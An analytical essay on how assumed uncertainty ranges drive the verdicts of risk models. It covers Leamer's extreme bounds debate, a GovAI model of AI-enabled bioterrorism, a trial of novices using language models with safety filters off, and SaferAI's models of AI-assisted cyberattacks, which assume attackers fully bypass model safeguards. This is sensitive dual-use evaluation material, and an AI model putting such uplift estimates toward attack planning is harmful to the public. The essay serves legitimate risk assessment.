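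The last column shows that overconfidence can lead a company to reject a study that would reveal its mistake. If a very good study of attempts cost $1 million, a company that was overconfident about attempts would value it at no more than $0.6 million and turn it down. Value-of-information calculations assume that the present ranges are correct, so they are least reliable for the parameters about which the assessor is most overconfident. It makes sense to repeat the calculations with wider ranges before rejecting a study.

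They also require a price for harm. A company's losses are naturally measured in dollars, but people may reasonably refuse to put a dollar figure on a pandemic. Those who refuse can still ask the weaker question of whether any plausible finding would change what they do.

### Leamer's demand and its critics

Edward Leamer's test requires assumptions wide enough to be credible and conclusions narrow enough to be useful. It came out of a dispute about statistics in economics. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) wrote that economists like to compare themselves to farm researchers who assign fertiliser to plots at random, and he called this image grossly misleading. Economists mostly work with non-experimental data and have to choose which other influences to allow for. According to *The Other Transformation in Econometric Practice*, he attacked both the "whimsical" assumptions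 behind these choices and the fragility of the results that depended on them.

Leamer's remedy was extreme bounds analysis. The researcher separates the variables that clearly belong in the model from the doubtful ones, estimates the effect of interest under the different ways of combining the doubtful ones, and reports the highest and lowest estimates. If they have opposite signs, the finding is fragile. When Leamer used the method to study whether executions deter murder, he concluded that the answer depended mainly on what the researcher believed beforehand. He explains in BITSS's *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?* that he designed tools of this kind because nobody can commit to one particular prior distribution. With these tools, the researcher can show how the conclusion varies with the prior.

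One objection to this standard is that hardly any conclusion would meet it. Adding another doubtful variable can widen the bounds but never narrow them, and a single odd combination is enough to make a finding fragile, even if that combination fits the data badly. In the three-factor example, the extreme results are 0.003% and 12.6% a year, which fall on either side of the 0.5% limit, so the verdict is fragile. With the narrower range for attempts, the extremes are 0.01% and 4%, and the verdict is still fragile, even though the system would be under the limit in 80% of simulations.

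Other critics, McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), argued in *What will take the con out of econometrics?* that the bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions on how the model's parameters relate to one another. They agreed that applied econometrics had problems but wrote that extreme bounds analysis was "not the medicine to cure an ailing patient". In a discussion paper with the same title, McAleer and Pagan showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for removing the doubtful variables, a standard measure of how much worse a model fits without them. The method therefore gave researchers no information they couldn't already get. It also left them free to decide which variables were doubtful, much as they had been free to decide which results to publish.

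Angrist and Pischke responded differently in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*. They recommended better research designs, especially experiments and natural events that resemble them, so that studies need fewer doubtful assumptions. The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview* sums up their view as accepting Leamer's diagnosis but not necessarily his prescription. In *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*, Leamer (2010) called their case stunningly good, then wondered whether he had been carried away, and stood by his original argument.

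In the three-factor example, better design would help with some parameters more than others. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI system and measure how often they succeed at a laboratory task, but they can't run an experiment on how many people attempt mass murder. The range for attempts will still rest on judgement, so evaluators will still have to ask Leamer's question about whether the verdict would hold under other credible judgements.

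The fragility objection is strong against using extreme bounds as a pass-or-fail test, because a test that nearly every assessment fails can't separate good ones from bad ones. It is much weaker against reporting which assumptions reverse the verdict and how far they have to change. Critics also object that the ranges are arbitrary, but this applies to any set of ranges, including a single preferred one, so it is hardly a reason to publish only that one.

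### Choosing ranges to get an answer

Leamer thought researchers rarely used his methods because "their honesty seems destructive", a remark that Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) quote in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* The title refers to a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is confusing him with Latin. The paper argues that modellers sometimes use mathematics to confuse people in the same way, and it proposes sensitivity auditing, a review of the whole process behind a model, including the motives of the people who built it.

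Auditors who follow the seven rules of sensitivity auditing check whether the modellers are using the model as rhetoric, look for hidden assumptions, and check whether anyone has played down uncertainty. They find the assumptions that strongly affect the result before a critic does, insist on openness, and ask whether the model addresses the right problem. Finally, they vary all the assumptions together and focus on the one result that matters for the decision.

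Narrowing an input's range is the better-known abuse. Saltelli and colleagues follow Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz in using "garbage in, garbage out" for work in which analysts suppress the uncertainty of the inputs to keep the output from becoming indeterminate. One of their examples is the pricing of bundled mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The formula needed the correlation between defaults, and analysts estimated it from a short period of rising house prices, which made joint defaults look very unlikely. Saltelli and colleagues also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote that modellers aimed to maximise the share of poor mortgages that could get the top credit rating. A rating is a threshold, so the modellers had a reason to find assumptions that put the mortgages just above it.

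A developer can gain from widening a range when somebody else has the burden of proof. Suppose the median for some hazard is 2.5% a year, and a regulator may act only if it is at least 90% sure that the rate exceeds 0.5%. With the spread from the narrower version of the example, the regulator can be 93% sure and may act, but with the original, wider spread it can be only 84% sure and may not. Saltelli and colleagues cite accounts of tobacco companies that amplified doubts about the harm from smoking, and of firms that did the same to avoid stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. If a developer instead has to show that its system is safe, it gains from narrow ranges. An auditor can therefore predict the likely direction of any distortion from who has the burden of proof.

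Much of the auditor's work is finding assumptions that have no range at all. Dutch government scientists calculated that overhead power lines added 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a national total of about 110. A later review identified 35 assumptions behind this figure, ranked them by their likely influence on the result, and scored the quality of the evidence for each (its "pedigree"). The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest pedigree. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia in the first place, which the ministry had asked the scientists to assume. If it is false, power lines add zero cases, which is outside the published range.

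The most direct way to keep assessors from choosing ranges to suit an answer is to fix the ranges before anyone knows the result. Before running the model, the assessor writes down each range, the shape of its distribution, any correlations, the threshold, and the rule for comparing the result with the threshold. The rule is included because someone who picked it afterwards could choose the verdict without changing any range.

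Fixing ranges in advance is a problem when they turn out to be wrong. The STICS crop model team noticed only from the outputs that its original ranges allowed unrealistic leaf areas, and the Yucca Mountain assessors would have been wrong to keep their percolation range after the new evidence arrived. In such cases, the assessor can revise the range but should publish the verdict under both the old and new ranges and explain the change.

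Registering the ranges in advance protects less in a misuse model than registering an analysis does in an experiment. A researcher who registers an analysis before a drug trial doesn't know how the patients will respond. But when a model only multiplies three or four numbers, an assessor who knows the threshold can work out in a minute that a ratio of 30 for attempts will pass and a ratio of 40 will fail. The people who set the ranges should therefore have no stake in the verdict and preferably not know the threshold, and somebody else should calculate the break-even values afterwards.

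Publishing the model lets outsiders try their own ranges. Saltelli and colleagues favour this, and cite guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget that third parties should be able to reproduce an agency's analysis and see how far it depends on particular choices. They add that opponents of a regulation may use demands for transparency to delay it, by requesting endless documentation. This tactic is hard to use against a short model with four inputs, because the assessor can print the whole calculation, every range and the width at which the verdict changes on a single page.

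## Ranges in models of AI-enabled biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, examines what a worrying result on a test of an AI system's biological abilities would imply about the risk to society. Its model multiplies six parameters to estimate how many people "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or very small groups, might kill each year by releasing a virus that starts an epidemic. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person. The link between the test result and the risk relies mostly on assumed ranges.

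### Six parameters and three groups

The calculation is

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"People" means those with a given level of education and enough money to try. Laboratory success is the share of them who could produce a known virus under ideal conditions, and operational success is the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles such as the police. The attempt rate is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. An epidemic means at least 10,000 deaths.

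Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The table gives his central values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
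| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

Righetti uses 100,000 simulations to estimate the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The median estimate of expected deaths across the simulations is 2,000 a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. The mean is higher than the median.

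### Where the ranges came from

The number of people is the parameter best supported by evidence. Righetti started with US degree statistics, estimated how many graduates are of working age and could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a worldwide figure.

He had much less evidence about laboratory success. An earlier assessment by 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. A larger survey, described below, implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. As a check, he also calculated error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, which gave about 0.02% and 13%. His range for PhDs, 5% to 50%, is below the 12 experts' range for highly skilled people, although PhDs and "highly skilled people" may not be the same group.

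The estimated attempt rate depends mostly on the choice of reference class. Righetti judged that about two people with science degrees in the past 30 years might have turned to epidemic weapons if they could, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Publicly known attempts and plots by Americans to assassinate their president give a rate of about 0.1 per million. His estimate of 0.03 for science graduates is halfway between these on a logarithmic scale. Answers in the larger survey ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million for the same group, but Righetti thought some were unreasonably high and gave more weight to the reference classes. This is reasonable if respondents misread the question, as he suspects, but it also reduced a ten-thousandfold disagreement to a hundredfold range.

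Public records may also miss many attempts. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If the records of people interested in epidemic weapons were equally incomplete, correcting for this would raise the 0.01 per million figure to the top of his range.

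The model multiplies three judgements, of 40%, 50% and 80%, to get a 16% chance of an epidemic, rounded to 20%. Some of the reasoning is withheld because it is sensitive, so readers can't fully check this parameter. Survey respondents had split into two camps on one of the underlying questions, and a single range of 10% to 40% doesn't show that split. The range for deaths comes from the history of natural pandemics, where the average depends greatly on how much weight the analyst gives to the rare ones that kill more than 100 million people. Leaving those out lowers the average from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

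The central values in the table are less important than they look. Righetti's text says he raises the operational success rate of science graduates to 50%, because anyone able to do the laboratory work is probably unusually competent. However, the table of estimates gives 26%, and other tables in the report give 33%. Some of those other tables also label the row as the share who would be caught, although the model treats it as the share who succeed. The range runs from 10% to 70%, and its geometric midpoint is 26%, so the simulation probably used the endpoints to calculate its central value. The same seems to have happened with the attempt rate for everyone else. Righetti's figure for the chance of an attack from this group, 0.05% a year, fits a median of 0.03 attempts per million, the midpoint of the range, rather than the 0.01 he lists.

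### Which ranges cause the spread

Applying the earlier formula for a product of lognormal inputs to Righetti's ranges, one group at a time, gives these shares of the variance on the logarithmic scale:

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 10% | 21% |
| Operational success | 2% | 6% |
| Attempt rate | 38% | 33% |
| Chance of an epidemic | 3% | 3% |
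| Deaths in an epidemic | 38% | 33% |

(Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100%.)

The shares are approximate because Righetti adds three groups together and uses a different distribution for probabilities. But they are consistent with his explanation that the intervals are wide because nobody knows how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack or how bad the worst epidemics would be. Laboratory success, the parameter that tests of AI systems mostly address, accounts for only 10% to 21%.

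The chance of an epidemic ranks near the bottom because Righetti gave it a fourfold range. If he had used a range of 2% to 80% to cover both camps, its share for biology PhDs would have risen from 3% to about 20%.

Righetti also changed individual parameters for science graduates and held the rest fixed. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their attempt rate to one per million keeps expected deaths below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. An analysis that changes one parameter at a time would miss this combined effect. But an attempt rate of one per million is more than three times the upper end of Righetti's own range, so the last figure is for a case he considers unlikely.

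### From a test result to a higher risk

Righetti's main scenario supposes that future AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, an AI system raises the share of science graduates who can produce a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In the second, a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Assuming no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000.

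Righetti changes none of the numbers in response to the second test, because he assumes that the AI system's help with operations is roughly offset by the lower average competence of the newly capable people, compared with those who could already do the laboratory work. He does change several numbers that neither test measures. He doubles the laboratory success rate to 40% for biology PhDs and raises it tenfold for everyone else. He also doubles the attempt rate for both of the larger groups, because more people might try something that has become easier.

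The number of capable people grows elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt attacks. Judging by the medians, biology PhDs account for roughly two thirds of the attacks in the baseline and less than a fifth in the scenario. An assessor would therefore want to know the attempt rate among PhDs when studying present risk, and among science graduates when studying the scenario.

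The result also depends heavily on the doubling of the attempt rate. Without it, a rough calculation from the medians gives a four- to fivefold rise, with about two fifths less risk than in the scenario. Righetti's link between success and attempts is plausible, but a laboratory trial can't show whether the rate would double, stay the same or grow tenfold.

### Does the scenario amount to severe harm?

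Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure that US emergency planners use, so 12,000 extra deaths come to about $100 billion a year. His range is $10 billion to $1 trillion. He concludes that the scenario meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. He quotes the definition as covering "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

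Whether this holds depends on which half of the definition the assessor uses. If the added damage is lognormal with Righetti's median and range, the chances of exceeding three possible thresholds are:

| Threshold for added harm per year | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| 2,000 deaths (about $17.5 billion) | 89% |
| $100 billion | 50% |
| $200 billion | 31% |

The verdict is fairly robust if "thousands" means at least 2,000 deaths, but much weaker if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, because the median is below that. But the mean of the same distribution is about $270 billion, so an assessor who uses the mean would find that the scenario also meets the financial threshold. The dollar figure is only the value assigned to the deaths, and economic losses such as closed businesses would add to it.

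The increase would have to be six times smaller to fall below 2,000 deaths a year. The attempt rates alone could reduce it that much, since their ranges extend down to a tenth of their medians. The size of an epidemic could also do so alone. To have the same effect, the chance of an epidemic would have to fall to about 3%, well below Righetti's 10%.

The analysis above treats the definition as a limit on average yearly harm, but it could instead refer to the harm from a single event. In that case, every epidemic in the model qualifies, whatever the ranges, because each kills at least 10,000 people. But the baseline then qualifies too, and the developer still needs to decide how likely such an event has to be before stronger safeguards are necessary, because the wording that Righetti quotes gives no probability.

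### Eleven reviewers who had read the draft

Righetti asked 11 people to review his estimates in March and April 2025. Six were experts, chosen partly because their published views differed. The other five were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended them, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand. He suggested that reviewers spend about five hours on the task, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

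The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and then gave 5th and 95th percentiles for each parameter, group and scenario. An online version of the model showed them the results of their estimates. They could then give a final estimate that differed from the model's, and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's.

| Median estimates | Epidemics per year, baseline | Epidemics per year, with AI | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, with AI |
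|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

(The web summary, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives probabilities of 0.1% and 0.6%, the same as the reviewers' medians, along with about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.)

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to his own, which is true relative to the width of the ranges. But the verdict depends on the increase, and the estimates of that differ more. Subtracting one median from the other gives 12,000 extra deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts alone. This is only a rough guide, because the median increase can differ from the increase in the medians. Still, the experts' figures put the scenario at the edge of "thousands" of deaths and at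 less than a tenth of $200 billion.

Some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap. Righetti combined the ranges by taking the median of the percentiles, which hides such disagreements. Even so, the combined ranges span about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

The reviewers may also have agreed with Righetti because they had read his numbers first. He acknowledges that giving them more information risked anchoring them to it. The estimates of the attempt rate for science graduates show one sign of anchoring. The superforecasters' median range was 0.01 to 1 per million, not far from Righetti's, while people in the larger survey, who hadn't seen his estimates, gave answers as high as 100 per million. The comparison isn't exact, because a median range leaves out the extremes. The reviewers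 may also have understood the question better. Righetti could have tested for anchoring by withholding the draft from half of the reviewers until everyone had answered once.

### A larger survey and a missed forecast

The larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments.

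These results resemble Righetti's, but the survey covers all human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, while Righetti covers only those caused by lone attackers and sets the minimum at 10,000 deaths. Righetti also used the survey's answers to set some of his ranges, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test in April 2025. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if some condition holds can give that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly. Now that AI has met the condition by matching the top team, the experts' answers imply a risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%.

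The experts might instead decide that the test matters less than they had thought. Their other answers give some reason to suspect this. The median estimate of the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce influenza virus was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for a good test score. Real ability in so many people should be more dangerous than a model's answers to questions, so the experts may not have distinguished carefully between the scenarios.

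The experts' estimate in the survey also depended heavily on assumed safeguards. It fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get round their restrictions and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about nine tenths of the increase. If they had the same effect in Righetti's scenario, the 12,000 extra deaths would drop to about 1,300, which is below 2,000.

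### A trial in a real laboratory

Neither study had good data on how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti was a senior author, reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

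The main measure of success was completing three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

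The researchers had expected far more success and planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The panel overestimated both novices' ability and the help they would get from AI, whereas participants in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. Raising the panel's forecasts to correct for the survey's underestimate would therefore have made them less accurate.

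### The measured range and the assumed rise

Righetti's scenario assumes that AI multiplies the success rate of science graduates by 11, which is more than four times the upper end of the measured interval, but the two numbers come from different situations.

| | Righetti's scenario | The trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Future systems | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Participants | Science graduates | Mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields and 18% from outside science |
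| Time | Three months | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Task | One complete procedure | Separate tasks, some of them simplified, with a laboratory and materials provided |
| Success without AI | 1% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | 11% | 5.2% |

An 11-fold increase was hardly possible in the trial, because 11 times 6.6% is 73%, so the increase in percentage points is a fairer comparison. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes the scenario's ten-point increase. The trial would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting an increase that large. The result is moderately good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's threshold, at least for people like the trial's participants with eight weeks to work.

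The trial result doesn't contradict Righetti's conclusion, which concerns what would follow if a system reached the threshold. But an assessor who wants to know the risk from the models in the trial should use the measured range instead of the assumed rise. If AI multiplied every group's laboratory success by 1.42 and changed nothing else, Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths would become about 2,800. The ends of the interval give about 1,500 and 5,200. With uncertainty in the other parameters included, the chance that AI adds at least 2,000 deaths a year is roughly 30%, compared with almost 90% in the scenario, using the same model and threshold.

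That 30% depends on assuming that a result for novices applies to people with doctorates and that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. The trial may also have been too short to observe the people who would account for most successes. According to Righetti's analysis of the larger survey, about 85% of the successes among science graduates would come from those who keep trying for at least six months. AI might help such people more than it helps beginners, because they would have time to learn to use it. It might also help them less, because they would eventually have solved the same problems without it.

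### How the evidence has changed since

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes in biology, and people are getting better at using them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more heavily didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could test this, so more practice might not have helped much.

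In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. They cite a later analysis arguing that studies like this one understate the risk, because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many experts believe and current models can guide a user accurately. That argument is about the knowledge models can provide, and another trial would be needed to show how many novices could act on their advice. The review also cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biological tasks done at a computer.

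Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift figures such as 1.42 and 4.16, which is a reason not to combine them into a single range, because the studies vary from written tests to real laboratory work. They want evaluators to measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and to report the results for each type of user. In Righetti's model, an uplift of 4.16 would raise the laboratory success rate of science graduates from 1% to about 4%, but only if the gain in accuracy on a computer carried over fully to laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes in a post on the trial that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Few of the trial's participants finished, although they had o3 and several other leading models.

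### Doubts about the other parameters

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded that the available evidence didn't support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and that researchers lacked well-founded models of how AI would increase that risk. The laboratory trial and Righetti's model, which came later, answer part of this criticism by measuring one parameter and giving an explicit account of the rest, but the evidence for the attempt rate has hardly improved.

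In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published by the news outlet Transformer, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. If motivation is the main barrier, an AI system that teaches laboratory skills would add less risk than a model with a fixed or rising attempt rate predicts, because the people it helps would be even less inclined to attack than those who already have the skills.

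Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people using AI than about novices. Righetti's model only partly captures this concern. He assumes that 20% of biology PhDs could already succeed in the laboratory, so even perfect help could raise their success rate at most fivefold. Science graduates start at 1% and could improve a hundredfold. Skilled attackers might be more dangerous mainly because they could cause a worse epidemic, but the model uses the same chance of causing an epidemic and the same number of deaths for every group. The median expert and the median superforecaster among Righetti's reviewers both thought that the chance should differ between groups.

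Some of these ranges could still narrow. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to improve the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, though he expects that parameter to be harder to estimate than the others. Batalis notes that cybersecurity analysts, by contrast, have a huge sample of both successful and failed attacks.

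## Ranges in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, but records of them are incomplete. Attackers publish little about their work, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they notice. Researchers at SaferAI found that sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Modellers therefore still rely on judgement for many ranges, especially for the effect of AI.

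### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues published a six-step method in December 2025. The assessor chooses attack scenarios, breaks each one into parameters, and estimates those parameters for a world without AI. The assessor then picks measurable indicators of AI capability, asks experts how each level of an indicator would change each parameter, and combines the answers with Monte Carlo simulation.

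*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The SaferAI team built the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. It favoured combinations that have been common in the past and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Because of how the team chose the scenarios, that proportion can't be applied to cyberattacks in general.

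For the baseline, the team mostly used figures from the previous two or three years, and one specialist reviewed each model. The team assumed that any AI that attackers had in those years was too weak to solve even the study's easiest benchmark task. If some attackers already had useful help from AI, the baseline includes part of AI's effect and the estimated uplift is too small.

### From a benchmark score to a parameter

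The indicators are two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies paid a reward. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and defined an AI system's capability level by the hardest task it could complete. Experts then estimated each parameter at five levels.

Asking experts for ranges takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten parameters, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with its own range, in each of two rounds. To shorten the task, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Perfect AI help with one such step could raise the overall success rate by at most 18%, so leaving it out is reasonable. But leaving out three such steps could miss an increase of up to 63%.

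The connection between a benchmark and a parameter is also an assumption, and it is weaker for some scenarios than for others. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the phishing scenario had the largest uplift with AI capabilities as of October 2025. The simulated experts who gave that estimate mentioned AI's ability to write personalised emails, which a score on hacking puzzles doesn't measure.

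Other parameters have no range. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, which fixes the probability of getting past its safeguards at 100%. They also leave out new defences. The SaferAI team acknowledges both simplifications and suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Until that factor is added, no sensitivity analysis of these models can show how much safeguards matter.

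### How the network combines the estimates

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The benchmark scores are at the top and affect the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success of each step and the damage.

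An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. The computer multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies the result by the other three parameters to get the expected damage per year.

For each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every parameter from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's estimates together, which Bates's simulation did not do. But the method doesn't fully capture a single expert's uncertainty, because only the benchmark scores link parameters such as attempts and success in the network.

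The team uses beta distributions, which have a fixed minimum and maximum. These limits are 0 and 1 for probabilities. For quantities such as damage, the team computes limits that fit the expert's range, and no draw can fall outside them. But the team expects damage per attack to have a long upper tail, and recommends modelling that tail separately.

### How uncertain the totals are

The team calculated the distribution of yearly damage for each scenario at three levels of AI capability: no AI, the AI of October 2025, and an AI system that could complete every task in the benchmarks. In almost all the models, the distribution became wider and flatter as capability rose. Some of this widening would occur even if the relative uncertainty stayed the same, because doubling every possible outcome quadruples the variance.

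The ransomware model gives better evidence that the uncertainty really grows. After the team rescaled the distributions so that the middle half of each had the same width, the tails of the human experts' distributions still became heavier at each level. Careful experts should show this pattern, since nobody has observed attackers using an AI system that solves every task.

The team used Borgonovo's delta index to find out which parameters cause the uncertainty. To calculate it, the analyst fixes one parameter, measures how much the distribution of the result changes, and averages this change over the parameter's possible values. Unlike a Sobol' index, the delta index reflects changes in the distribution's shape as well as its variance, but it depends on the assumed ranges in the same way.

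Fixing any one of the four main parameters left much of the uncertainty in place, and the team concluded that all four contribute to a similar degree. But uncertainty can remain after fixing any one parameter even when the contributions are unequal. In the three-factor example, no single parameter explains all the uncertainty, but attempts account for 75% of it on the logarithmic scale. If the four indices are close together, small changes in the ranges could easily reorder them, so the result gives little guidance on which parameter to study first.

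The team also calculated how much each parameter contributes to the increase in average damage. When damage is a product of parameters, each parameter's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which damage rose. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the success rate, damage would rise sixfold, with 39% of the rise due to attackers and 61% due to the success rate. No parameter was the main cause across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

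### Narrower ranges that lowered the risk

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. One reason was that the simulated experts' estimates allowed for current AI tools misleading attackers or slowing them down. The other was that the baseline ranges were often very skewed, with a long tail of high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the same parameters with AI.

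An invented case shows how this can reverse a comparison. For quantities, the team's distribution has a mean of

(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate of the number of attacks has a best guess of 10, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 100. Its mean is 23.5. With AI, the best guess rises to 12, but the range narrows to between 6 and 20, so the mean falls to 12.3. The modeled number of attacks nearly halves even though the estimator thinks AI makes attacks more common.

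The same effect lowered individual parameters in three other scenarios, although increases elsewhere outweighed it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers but describes them as useful for relative comparisons. The second claim is too strong here, because the change in ranges distorted the relative comparison between risk with and without AI. An assessor could avoid this by asking for a multiplier on the baseline value, so that the baseline's uncertainty carries over to the estimate with AI.

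Published error bars can also be misleading. The team divides damage with AI by the average baseline damage, so the bars show uncertainty about damage with AI but not about the baseline.

### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they gave estimates for only one model, the ransomware model for smaller firms. For all nine models, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

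For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But for quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when a model multiplies quantities, so if three are each 70% too low, the total is 37 times too low. The human experts' estimate of the rise in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models, which have no human estimates of AI's effect, probably understate the risk.

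The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and their uncertainty didn't grow steadily with capability but was lowest for the AI of October 2025. They sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although they were told in the prompt that it could also solve all the easier ones.

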